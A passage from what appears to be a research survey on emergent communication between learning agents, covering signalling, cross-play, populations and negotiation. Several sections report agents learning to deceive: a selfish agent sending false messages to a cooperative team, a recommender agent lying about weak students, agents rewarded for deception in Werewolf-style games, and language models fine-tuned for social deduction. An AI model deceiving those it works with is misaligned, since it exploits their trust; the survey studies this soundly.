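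The information also has to improve the receiver's decisions by enough to matter. In the small arena, signals made little difference because a robot searching alone found the food soon enough. In an arena one and a half metres across, robots that signalled at the food scored 0.551, compared with 0.387 for robots that never signalled. Beacon robots scored only 0.229, presumably because following a partner that hasn't found the food wastes time. Each habit had only one run, so these figures can't show how often each would evolve. *MECoBench* (2026) finds a related pattern among language-model agents, which lose most from being unable to communicate when their tasks have to be done in sequence.

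Third, messages must be accurate enough for how the receiver uses them. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models a chain of learners in which each generation learns partly from the one before. When the channel carried too little information, later generations did worse than the first. At zero capacity, learners received nearly the same message whatever their teachers knew, but they still treated it as evidence. A receiver that knew how unreliable the channel was could have ignored the message and relied on its own experience.

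Finally, the benefit has to exceed the total penalty for the messages that produce it. The learned code raised the vehicle's chance of reaching the goal by 0.74 over guessing, and reaching it earned 1 point. If a trip took all 160 decisions and the observer sent a symbol at each one, a penalty of 0.005 points per symbol would cancel the gain. If the observer instead named the sector once, to a vehicle that could remember it, the penalty could be nearly 150 times as large before it cancelled the gain.

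## Populations of agents and whether strangers understand each other

Two trained agents can understand each other almost perfectly without sharing a language in the way that two speakers of English do. Speakers of English also understand the sentences they produce themselves, and they understand other speakers they have never met. An agent may manage any of these without the others, so each needs its own test. Self-play and cross-play show whether partners and strangers understand each other. Pairing an agent with a copy of itself shows whether it speaks and listens in the same code. (Confusingly, some papers call this last test "self-play" as well.)

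### Agents that can't understand themselves

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, built a game in which two networks with identical designs swap roles at random. One sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, such as a knife and a spoon. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one picks a tool, and both get a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit.

Pairs of agents that exchanged messages chose the right tool 97.4% of the time, compared with 88.5% for pairs trained without messages. But when an agent played with a copy of itself, the score fell to 67%, lower than if it had ignored the messages and picked whichever tool is more useful on average. Each agent had its own idiolect, a code peculiar to one speaker, which its partner had learned to understand.

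The agents probably scored 67%, which is above chance, because they knew which tools are generally useful, not because their idiolects partly overlapped. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested for overlap by training a classifier to identify the fruit and tools from conversations in which agent A had the fruit, then testing it on conversations in which agent B had it. The classifier did no better than guessing from how common each object was.

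Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, found the same problem in a foraging game. Two agents on a small grid must together pick up the higher-scoring of two items, but each sees only one item's score. At every step, each agent sends one of four tokens.

| Agents trained together | Success with a training partner | Success with own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 6.5% |
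| Two, which also practised with their own copies | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three | 97.7% | 94.4% |

A score of 6.5% is much worse than agents achieve without messages. Even in a harder test, where both items had high scores, agents that could neither communicate nor see each other succeeded 40% of the time. An agent that hears its own idiolect interprets the tokens according to its partner's code and confidently does the wrong thing, rather than treating them as meaningless.

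Partners can coordinate perfectly and still disagree about what a signal means. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) puts sender and receiver in separate environments, so the sender never sees what the receiver does. Both learn only whether the action earned a reward. Every population learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some, the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action than the receiver did.

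These misunderstandings did no harm until the agents got new partners. They had 10,000 rounds to adapt but failed to coordinate reliably with the new partners. However, the random exploration in their learning rule had ended halfway through the first phase, long before the new partners arrived. Agents that kept exploring might have repaired some of the damage.

### What a third agent changes

Suppose agents A, B and C take turns as sender and receiver in the shapes game, with three shapes and three tokens. C can read each token in only one way, so it can understand both A and B only if they speak the same code. A also has to understand B, so A must listen in the code they both speak. The same reasoning applies to the other agents, so all three use one code for both speaking and listening. With only two agents, A can speak one code and B another, as long as each listens in the other's code.

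This reasoning holds only if every agent meets every other. If B and C both talk to A but never to each other, they must both speak the code A understands, but they may themselves understand only a different code, the one A speaks. They will then misunderstand each other when they first meet. In simulations, Kondylidis and colleagues also found that shared interpretations were guaranteed only when there were at least three agents and all of them interacted.

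Neural networks behave in much the same way. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave each of two agents part of a picture of a coloured shape. After exchanging messages, both agents had to choose the right caption from ten. Agents trained in pairs scored 10%, the chance level, when paired with copies of themselves. Agents trained in communities of three or more did as well with copies of themselves as with each other.

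The three-agent argument assumes there are no spare tokens. With spare tokens, A could use tokens 0 to 2 and B could use tokens 3 to 5, and C could learn both codes. Graesser and colleagues' agents had 256 possible messages and still converged, so spare messages don't always lead to separate codes. But they can when some agents only speak and others only listen.

Toquebiau and colleagues compared populations of ten agents in which each agent only spoke or only listened with populations in which every agent did both. In each scene, the speaker had to single out one of ten photographs of faces using one of 100 symbols. Both kinds of population trained until they succeeded 95% of the time. When all agents did both, two agents chose the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time. With fixed roles, they did so only 16% of the time, because the listeners had learned each speaker's own way of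 using the symbols. The fixed-role populations also needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, compared with 500,000 for the others.

Changing roles may not be the only reason for the higher agreement. The agents that both spoke and listened used the same internal representations for both tasks, which links their speaking and listening codes. They were also trained to imitate the speaker they had just heard. In a related comparison, removing imitation lowered agreement from 83% to 68%, still far above the 14% for fixed roles.

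Two agents alone can develop a single code if they practise with their own copies, as the table shows. The survey *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes another way, the obverter method. The sender builds its message one symbol at a time, choosing the symbol that would best convey the object to itself as a listener. Neither method makes the pair's code match that of a separately trained pair.

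### When communities meet

Graesser and colleagues next trained two communities of ten agents separately and then let some members of each play with members of the other. After 200,000 plays, they tested pairs drawn from the two communities. The result depended on how many of the 100 possible cross-community pairs were in contact:

| Share of cross-community pairs in contact | Success between communities |
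|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 15% | 51% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 66% |

Increasing contacts beyond about 20% made no difference, but success fell from 66% to 52% when games between communities were half as frequent as games within them instead of twice as frequent. Agents that never played with the other community also learned to communicate with it, because the code spread through those that did play with it.

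To find out which community's code the agents had ended up using, the researchers paired the final agents with saved copies of the original ones. When one community was clearly larger, the final code was almost identical to that community's original code, and the smaller community's original agents understood it no better than chance. One likely reason is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and three form only 3, so if all these pairs play equally often, 94% of the games within communities reinforce the larger community's code.

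When the communities were equal or nearly equal in size, the final code was a mixture that the original agents on both sides partly understood. It was also simpler, which Graesser and colleagues compare to the simplification linguists report in creoles, languages that arise from contact between other languages. But they measure complexity by how unpredictable an agent's choice of message is in a given situation, so a simpler code is one that gives agents fewer ways of saying the same thing. The measure does not cover grammar.

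They also linked five communities in a chain. Neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as members of the same community did, while the two at the ends could barely communicate. Human dialects often form similar chains. Doubling the size of the middle community brought its neighbours closer to it, but made the more distant communities harder to understand. When every community was in contact with every other, no chain of dialects appeared.

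Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues saw a similar decline with distance among 15 foragers in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours and a copy of itself. When agents didn't train with their copies, an agent's messages could resemble those of a non-neighbour more than those of its own partners. The three-agent argument may explain this, since an agent's two neighbours both have to speak in a way that it understands, but it doesn't have to speak like them.

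So agents can understand others they have never met if a chain of intermediaries connects them, but no such chain exists between agents from separate runs.

### Does a larger population help?

In human experiments, larger groups tend to invent more systematic languages. Researchers expected the same of neural networks, and some early results were encouraging. *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019) reported preliminary evidence that networks trained in a population learned more useful representations of images than a single pair did.

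Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) ran a much more demanding test in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, in which a speaker described a photograph and a listener had to find it among 1,024 candidates. They trained populations of 1, 10 or 50 speaker-listener pairs, mixing the partners at random, and measured success on new photographs. Since training ten pairs takes about ten times as much computing as training one, they also compared the populations with the best of ten single pairs.

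| Training | New faces | New ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs, mixed | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs, mixed | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Mixing more partners brought no consistent benefit, but imitation among speakers did. The researchers periodically picked a group of speakers and trained them to copy the messages of the one with the best recent record. With 50 pairs, this raised success by 2.1 percentage points on faces and 1.4 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Imitation also made the agents less sensitive to noise in the images. But the best single pair still did better on ImageNet, and imitation did not help new listeners learn to identify people from the speakers'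 messages.

In voting, by contrast, all the listeners hear the same message, and the group chooses the photograph with the highest average probability. Voting happens only after training, so it can't change the code. It cancels some of the listeners' individual mistakes, for a gain of 0.3 points or less, but it requires several trained listeners at once.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, suspected that populations had failed to help because all their members learned at the same speed. They used a game in which the listener reconstructs an object with four attributes. When all agents learned equally fast, larger populations were no better. They then gave each agent its own probability of learning from a round, so that some learned much faster than others. With these differences, going from 2 speakers and 2 listeners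 to 20 of each made the code 22% more structured, meaning that similar objects got similar messages. Speakers also came to use nearly the same code, and results varied less between runs, but success on new objects hardly changed.

The explanation seems to be how fast speakers learn relative to listeners. A listener that learns fast can adapt to almost any set of distinct messages, so nothing pushes the speaker toward an orderly code. When listeners learn slowly, speakers have to find messages that those listeners already handle well. Rita and colleagues tested this with two speakers and two listeners, and the codes were best when the speakers learned much faster than the listeners. The best of these small groups also beat every larger population. A large mixed population may therefore help mostly because it is more likely to contain a few very slow listeners or very fast speakers. An experimenter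 can get the same effect with fewer agents by setting the learning speeds directly.

*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) reviews this mixed record. The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Chaabouni and colleagues mainly measured success on new images, while Rita and colleagues found their gains in structure and agreement between speakers. These measures can change independently, as the unchanged success on new objects shows.

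Results on whether agents share one code are more consistent. The big change comes between two and three agents. Graesser and colleagues found that each agent needed about the same amount of practice in larger communities as in smaller ones. Toquebiau and colleagues tested populations of up to 1,000 agents, keeping the practice per agent constant. Agreement on symbols stayed at 91% to 92%, while success fell slightly, from 99.0% with ten agents to 95.9% with 1,000. In the foraging game, codes became more structured as populations grew, up to about six agents, or 12 to 15 if they also practised with their own copies. But the most structured code came from two agents that practised with their own copies, and Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a code may be fitted too closely to one partner.

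### Codes that newcomers can learn

Unlike a stranger that has to succeed at once, a newcomer has time to practise, and structure makes a code easier for it to learn. Suppose objects come in four colours and four shapes. A code with a separate word for every combination has 16 words to learn, while one with a word for each colour and each shape has eight. Bailey and colleagues report several studies in which new listeners learned structured codes faster. Experimenters can also encourage structure by periodically replacing trained listeners with untrained ones. In one study, replacing all the listeners at once worked best.

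A structured language doesn't help strangers understand each other if they have no time to learn it. Two agents trained in separate runs may both put a colour word and a shape word in every message, but if each chose its words and their order at random, a listener from one run does no better than guessing when it hears the speaker from the other.

Newcomers also learn faster when everyone uses the same words, even if messages aren't built from parts. Toquebiau and colleagues varied how strongly agents imitated each other, then added a new listener to each population of 100. Each message was a single symbol. With no imitation, the newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95% success. With the strongest imitation, it needed fewer than 5,000. It had fewer synonyms to learn and saw each symbol used more consistently.

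### Coordinating with a stranger

Strangers from separate runs can coordinate only if something outside the code determines which of the n! equally good codes they both use.

In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called Other-Play. Their example is a game in which two players must pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. A pair that trains together will usually settle on one of the nine, but two players from different pairs match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better by choosing the tenth lever, which both can identify by its different reward.

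Other-Play trains agents to find such solutions by shuffling whatever can be swapped without changing the game. The lever that one player sees as the third might be the seventh for its partner. The agents can no longer coordinate by favouring one of the nine, but choosing the tenth lever still gives them a reward of 0.9 every time.

In the shapes game, however, agents trained with this method don't learn to communicate. The tokens are all interchangeable, so after shuffling, messages carry no information and the pair scores no more than the silence baseline. Other-Play also assumes that the designer knows which parts of the game are interchangeable, that both strangers trained with the method, and that it leads them to the same solution.

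Strangers can communicate if the tokens differ in a way that matters to everyone. Suppose 60% of shapes are pentagons, 30% are squares and 10% are triangles, and sending token 0 carries no penalty, while token 1 carries a penalty of 0.1 and token 2 a penalty of 0.2. The best code uses token 0 for pentagons, 1 for squares and 2 for triangles. It earns an average of 0.95 per round after penalties, compared with 0.6 for silence. Two strangers that both work this out will understand each other immediately. Kalesha Bullard and colleagues applied the idea to simulated bodies that signal by moving their joints, where some movements take more energy and some meanings come up more often.

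This requires both agents to have the same token penalties and the same shape frequencies, without ties. If squares and triangles each made up 20% of shapes, there would be two equally good codes, and strangers choosing between them at random would be right only 80% of the time. The agents also have to find the best code, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A pair that uses token 2 for pentagons incurs a larger penalty than necessary, but a sender that switches alone reduces the penalty by at most 0.2 and loses a full point when the receiver misunderstands.

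Understanding strangers within the same population is an easier goal. In 2023, Paul Michel and colleagues assigned each sender its own receiver and limited how much agents adapted to any others. In populations where only some pairs trained together, this helped agents communicate with members they hadn't trained with.

### Borrowing a human language

Designers can also choose the code themselves and teach it to every agent. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with teams of four agents that hunt prey on a grid. The researchers wrote a program that described in simple terms what each agent saw, such as whether the prey was to the north or south-east. The agents learned to produce and understand these descriptions while they learned to hunt.

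The researchers then mixed agents from up to four separate training runs and tested each kind of team in 25,000 games. The agents that had learned the language had the highest success rate in every mixture, and their performance fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. The performance of agents with invented codes fell more. Some of these agents had been trained to make their messages, which were lists of numbers, closer to a numerical encoding of the descriptions, but their performance fell about as much as that of agents whose codes had no connection to language.

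Some of the advantage probably comes from better hunting. Agents that learned the language but couldn't send messages still did better than silent agents that hadn't learned it, presumably because describing the scene taught them what to look for. The mixed teams also had to combine different hunting habits, so their scores don't measure understanding alone. In a more direct test, agents in an empty world received messages about prey that wasn't there. They generally became more likely to move in the direction named, though the effect was less clear for some directions, such as west.

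This approach avoids the problem of choosing among equally good codes, but someone has to write the program that supplies the descriptions and know in advance what is worth describing. That is easy for prey on a grid but would be much harder in a task where the designer doesn't know what the agents need to tell each other. Not knowing this is one of the main reasons to let agents develop their own code.

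## Neural networks trained with conflicting rewards

Nearly all the networks in the last two sections earned the same reward as their partners, so a sender had nothing to gain by misleading its partner. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained some of the first deep networks that had to communicate with a partner with different interests.

In their game, two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own value, from 0 to 10, for one item of each type, and can't see the other's. They take turns proposing a division, and either agent can end the game by accepting the other's last proposal. Each then earns the total value of its items. If time runs out first, or they agree on an impossible division, both get nothing. The time limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because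 with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

The agents may have two channels. The proposal channel lets each agent see the other's proposals, and an accepted proposal binds the agent that made it. The cheap-talk channel carries up to six symbols per turn, from a vocabulary of 11 that have no meaning at the start. When the proposal channel is closed, proposals still count, but an agent that accepts one does so without seeing its terms.

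Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents, which each earn only the value of their own items, and prosocial agents, which each earn the total value of both agents' items. The table shows the agents' joint reward as a share of the highest possible, averaged over 20 runs.

| Agents | Cheap talk only | No channel | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

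The selfish agents did no better with cheap talk than with no channel. Their joint scores were about what a pair gets if one agent takes everything. An agent's value for an item averages 5, and the higher of two agents' values averages 6.8, so taking everything yields roughly 73% of the maximum. Splitting every pile in half yields the same, so we can't tell from the joint score who got what. Cao and colleagues report that one agent did take everything, and that which agent did so alternated at random.

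The selfish agents' messages mostly repeated a single symbol. A classifier reading them guessed the agents' hidden values correctly 21% to 25% of the time, compared with 20% without them. For prosocial pairs, it guessed 81% of the second agent's values correctly. The second agent announced what it wanted, and the first divided the items accordingly.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, though they suspected that selfish agents might also learn to talk if they played each other repeatedly. Their results with a fixed limit of ten turns fit this conclusion less well, because selfish pairs scored 0.74 with cheap talk and only 0.23 without it. But 0.74 is again roughly what they would get if one agent took everything, so the gap may reflect the silent pairs' difficulty in reaching any valid deal rather than useful messages.

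### An agent that hid its offers

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They largely succeeded when agents could see each other's proposals. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, though it was now the first agent instead of the second. They could not reproduce the original cheap-talk result, in which the two agents' average shares were about equal. In the new runs, the first agent dominated just as it did with no channel, even after several weeks of work with help from the original researchers.

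One explanation was that inventing a code was too hard, so Noukhovitch and colleagues had each agent choose which of the three numbers in its proposal to show the other, instead of composing a message. To communicate, an agent only had to learn to show all three. The second agent seemed to be trying to communicate, but the first agent hid everything, and the rewards did not change.

The first agent does best by hiding information, because it gets nearly everything when neither agent can see the proposals and much less when both can. So it withheld information but did not lie. The test shows that one agent had a good reason not to invent a code for this game, but it doesn't show that selfish agents could invent one if both had a reason to.

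Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the game so that agents could no longer accept a proposal. To make a deal, an agent had to repeat the proposal its opponent had just made. Both agents now did badly without a communication channel. Cheap talk raised both agents' average scores, although training was somewhat chaotic and the total reward stayed low.

This supports the paper's claim that communication emerges only when both agents can gain from it. It is weaker evidence that agents can communicate despite strong conflict, because the new rule also gives them more in common. The agents can only make a deal by each matching a proposal they can't see, which is close to a coordination game.

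### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues built a second game to vary the conflict precisely. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle, and sends one token. The receiver's target is b degrees further around the circle, but the receiver sees only the token before it picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

If the token carries no information, each agent loses 90 degrees on average, for a total of 180. The lowest possible total loss is b, which occurs whenever the receiver picks a point on the shorter arc between the two targets. Communication can therefore reduce the total loss by at most 180 − b. When b = 0, the agents' interests are identical. When b = 180, the targets are opposite each other and the losses always add up to 180, so any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

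The researchers tested seven values of b from 0 to 180 degrees. For each value, they tried 100 combinations of training settings and reported the best, so the results show what is achievable rather than typical. Total loss rose steadily with b. From about 120 degrees, the information transmitted was erratic and negligible.

This matches Crawford and Sobel only in its trend, though Noukhovitch and colleagues present it as agreement. In the scout's game, each stretch of road that shares a message has to be 4b longer than the one before. The same rule applies here, but on a circle the last stretch borders the first, so the first would have to be longer than itself. If the receiver always answers a token in the same way, as it does in this experiment, no informative code is an equilibrium at any b above zero.

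The codes that the networks used at 30 or 60 degrees must therefore have kept changing. The researchers note that training generally never settled on one pair of strategies, even though losses stayed low. Similarly, messages in Elliott Wagner's populations carried information even though the populations never reached equilibrium. The networks' result is good evidence that learning agents with partly opposed interests can keep exchanging information, but it doesn't test the theory's limit on stable codes.

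### Messages read against the sender's interest

The networks seemed to communicate far better when the sender could send any number instead of a token. Even at b = 120, where tokens had failed, the total loss was low. But the receiver got almost all of the benefit. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two squared losses when both agents have the same loss every round.

| Outcome at b = 120 | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Total | Sum of squares |
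|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Receiver picks the midpoint | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Receiver picks its own target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

The results for the trained pairs were close to the last row of the table. Suppose the sender's target is at 40 degrees and its network turns 40 into some number. If the network always uses the same number for 40, the receiver can learn the match, add 120, and go to 160. The sender then loses 120, when it could have lost 90 by sending the same number for every target.

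The sender seems to have been trained too poorly to escape. The receiver learned from the exact size and direction of its error, while the sender learned by trial and error. When Noukhovitch and colleagues slightly changed how the sender's network sets the randomness of its messages, the losses became much more even, including at 120 degrees.

The receiver here was exploiting a cue, as an owl does when it hears a mouse, and the sender was neither lying nor withholding information. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and reserve "communication" for exchanges that benefit both sides.

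Two common measures would not show the difference, because neither depends on who gains. Total reward is the same in the last two rows, and it is the highest possible in both. Causal influence would also be high, because the receiver follows the number closely.

Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing training settings by the sum of squared losses, which favours an even split. This helps, but the table shows that it still ranks the exploited sender above silence, as it would for any b below about 127. They acknowledge that the measure is only a rule of thumb and recommend checking that each agent does better than in silence. At b = 120 that check is enough, since the sender's loss of 120 is worse than its loss of 90 in silence.

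### Paying agents to be influential

If selfish agents don't learn to use a channel, a designer could reward them for using it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in two apple-gathering games. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean a river for apples to grow, and in Harvest, agents that pick too greedily use up a shared supply. Each agent is rewarded only for the apples it gathers. Without extra incentives, the agents' messages had almost no connection to what the listeners did next. Lazaridou and Baroni cited this result, after the negotiation game, as a second negative result for selfish agents.

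The extra reward is essentially causal influence, calculated for the one message the speaker sent. Suppose a listener would go left 50% of the time, averaged over the messages the speaker might have sent, but goes left 90% of the time after this one. The reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the message doesn't change how likely the listener is to go left, the reward is zero.

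Agents with this reward learned faster and gathered more apples in total for most of training in both games. Their messages also revealed more about their own actions. Influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages can influence a listener only if they help it. The listener learns only from the apples it collects and can ignore messages, so it will respond only if responding gets it more apples. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these correlations come from 100 combinations of training settings and random starts, and a run that trained well for other reasons might have had both more influence and more apples.

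The argument also shows only that listening benefits the listener on average. Some messages could still be false, as in the partly false code from the shapes game. The influence reward is the same for a message that sends a listener to apples and one that sends it to bare ground, if both change its behaviour equally.

Jaques and colleagues expect repeated play to discourage lying, because a speaker that misleads its listeners will lose influence, but say this may not hold in one-off encounters. Their evidence shows no sign of lying, but they measured how consistently messages matched the speaker's actions, not whether the messages were true.

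In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of the network that writes messages got no reward for apples. This speaker was rewarded only for being listened to and gained nothing from where the listener went. The experiment shows that an added incentive can get agents that compete for apples to use a channel, but it provides little evidence about what a speaker would do if it could gain by misleading them.

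### One selfish agent in a trusting team

Cao and colleagues had already found that a selfish agent trained with a mixed community of ten got 97% to 100% of its maximum reward using cheap talk when tested with the prosocial members. The selfish agent didn't need to deceive them, because a prosocial agent is rewarded for the sum of both agents' rewards and so does better by accepting a division that gives it nothing than by making no deal.

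Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer case of lying. They first trained a cooperative team on a grid, where nearby agents exchange lists of numbers. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. In two of the three tasks, agents earn points for entering unvisited cells, either anywhere on the grid or only in its right-hand half. In the third, 16 agents must reach assigned cells without blocking each other.

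In the table, the first number in each cell is the selfish agent's average score, and the second is the average for its teammates.

| Task | Selfish agent can't send | Selfish agent can send | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the whole grid | 45.5 / 58.6 | 103.7 / 45.6 | 32.9 / 60.8 |
| Visit the right-hand half | 27.6 / 47.5 | 90.9 / 34.8 | 10.4 / 50.8 |
| Reach assigned cells | 17.8 / 28.0 | 37.7 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 27.1 |

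Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's score in every task and more than tripled it in the second. The result for the third task is less certain because the silent agent's scores there varied widely.

To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent saw. The network recovered the agents' surroundings and the cells they had covered fairly well from the team's messages, but it produced a false map from the selfish agent's messages. The teammates' internal estimates of which cells were already covered also became wrong.

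This fits the definitions of deception well. The team had an established code, the selfish agent sent messages that were false in that code, and it gained while its teammates lost. It exploited the team's reliance on messages, learned when all its members were cooperative. Nobody rewarded it for lying or harming anyone. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put agents in separate areas, so they no longer competed for the same cells, being able to send messages made no difference to performance.

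The selfish agent had two advantages that a real intruder might lack. Its training used information about how each change in its messages would alter its teammates' choices, which requires access to their networks. Its teammates also couldn't learn while it was learning. When they were allowed to learn, they recovered almost all of their losses, and the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned when it couldn't send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once for future work, so a selfish agent that kept learning might still find new lies as fast as its teammates learned to discount the old ones.

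### Learning to write misleading references

A sender has to be more careful when its receiver can adapt. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied this using a game in which a professor recommends students to a company. One student in three is strong. The company earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and sees only the professor's signal, a 0 or a 1. The professor earns 1 for every hire. The game has the same structure as the prosecutor and judge example, with different numbers, except that the professor has to learn what to signal.

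| Professor's policy | Professor earns | Company earns | Training that led there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals carry no information | 0 | 0 | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | DIAL |
| Recommends all strong and just under half of weak students | Almost 2/3 | Just above 0 | Learning with an added constraint |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the company never came to trust the professor's signals, and it hired nobody. The professor was honest under DIAL, a method designed for cooperative agents, because DIAL adjusts the professor's messages to improve the company's results.

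Lin and colleagues' method adds a penalty whenever following a signal would, on average, leave the company worse off than acting on a different one. With that penalty, the professor learned to lie about nearly half of the weak students. The company still hired everyone the professor recommended, because slightly more than half of them were strong.

So the professor lied and exploited the company's trust, but only up to the point where the company would have stopped listening. The "both must gain" test would count this as communication, because the company earns slightly more than it would without letters. The test can exclude the exploited sender on the circle and still allow systematic lying.

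The penalty, which the designer supplies, has much the same effect as making the sender commit to a policy in advance. Lin and colleagues say that their method removes the need for this commitment, which is true in the sense that the professor never announces a policy. During training, the method also uses the receiver's policy and an estimate of the receiver's rewards. When a professor was trained only on its own hires, the company ended up ignoring it, so the experiment doesn't show that selfish agents discover this kind of persuasion unaided.

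The penalty can also make the sender more honest. Lin and colleagues measured honesty as the difference between how often strong students and weak students get the same signal. This difference is 1 for an honest professor and about 0.5 for one who lies as profitably as possible. Honesty rose when they increased the penalty or required that the company gain more from the signals. A company that thinks ahead might achieve something similar by refusing to hire anyone until the letters improve, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

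In another task, the receiver walks around a small grid looking for a green apple, while the sender sees the whole grid and wants the receiver to walk to a red one. The sender again earned most with the new method, and earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

### Rival teams and hidden roles

Competition can also be between teams rather than between senders and receivers. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), two teams played a question-and-answer game about coloured shapes. The two agents in each team shared all rewards. A team that answered wrongly lost ten times as much if the other team was right, and in some versions each team could overhear the other.

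In the best version, the team that learned faster was right 78% of the time on new shapes, compared with 46% for a team trained alone. Selecting the better team explains part of the gap, since the better of two teams trained separately scored 58%. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the teams weren't really in conflict, because they were helping each other learn rather than competing for the same reward. No agent had a reason to lie to its partner, so this result is about how rivalry between teams affects the codes that cooperating partners use.

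In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a small group knows who is on which team and tries to go unnoticed, while the majority tries to identify its members. *RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) trained networks to play Werewolf and found that adding a communication channel greatly improved one class of players' chances of winning. The higher win rate shows that the channel mattered, but not whether any player lied over it. In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), networks playing a similar game learned to chase, camp, move in pairs and vote, which are ways of acting on suspicion that don't require false messages.

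*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes two sets of agents. One pursued only the rewards of the game, and the other also earned a reward for deceptive actions, based on a model of how actions change other players' beliefs. Deception by the second set shows that designers can train agents to deceive, but only the first set can show whether the conflict in the game is enough to produce deception.

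Researchers have since begun to train language models on these games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) points out that learning is hard partly because rewards come late and depend on luck and other players' actions, so an agent can't easily tell which statement helped it. How much lying can achieve also depends on the game. According to *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), players in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, can't disprove each other's statements, while players in Among Us move around a shared map and can compare what others say with what they saw.

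## Language-model agents that share a goal

Unlike the agents in earlier sections, language models already share a human language when they start interacting. Experiments with them can show whether agents benefit from using that language and whether they can adapt or replace it when told to, but most can't show how a language begins.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that human language is a poor medium for machines. A model represents a situation internally as long lists of numbers, and many different internal states can produce the same sentence, so a receiver can't fully recover the sender's state. They expect the resulting errors to add up over a long conversation. The argument is theoretical, and most tasks don't require full recovery. A message has to carry only what matters for the receiver's choice, as Chauhan and Bera proved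 for an optimal code, so one word is sometimes enough.

### One word before a hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this with a Stag Hunt. In each of three rounds, four agents choose at the same time between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and the hare hunters earn 3 each. All four hunting the stag and all four hunting hares are both equilibria. Hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others will do the same is above 30%. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be more than about 67% likely to do so.

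In the version with communication, each agent first broadcasts one word of its choice, which doesn't bind it to anything. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

| Group | Silent | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The four models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, each from a different developer. They could understand each other without practice because they had all learned English. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the words were "stag". A few agents used words such as "together" or "hunt", which worked less well, presumably because they don't specify which animal to hunt.

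The agents had good reason to believe each other. A hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting the stag. Each agent's only private information was its own plan, which it could share in one word.

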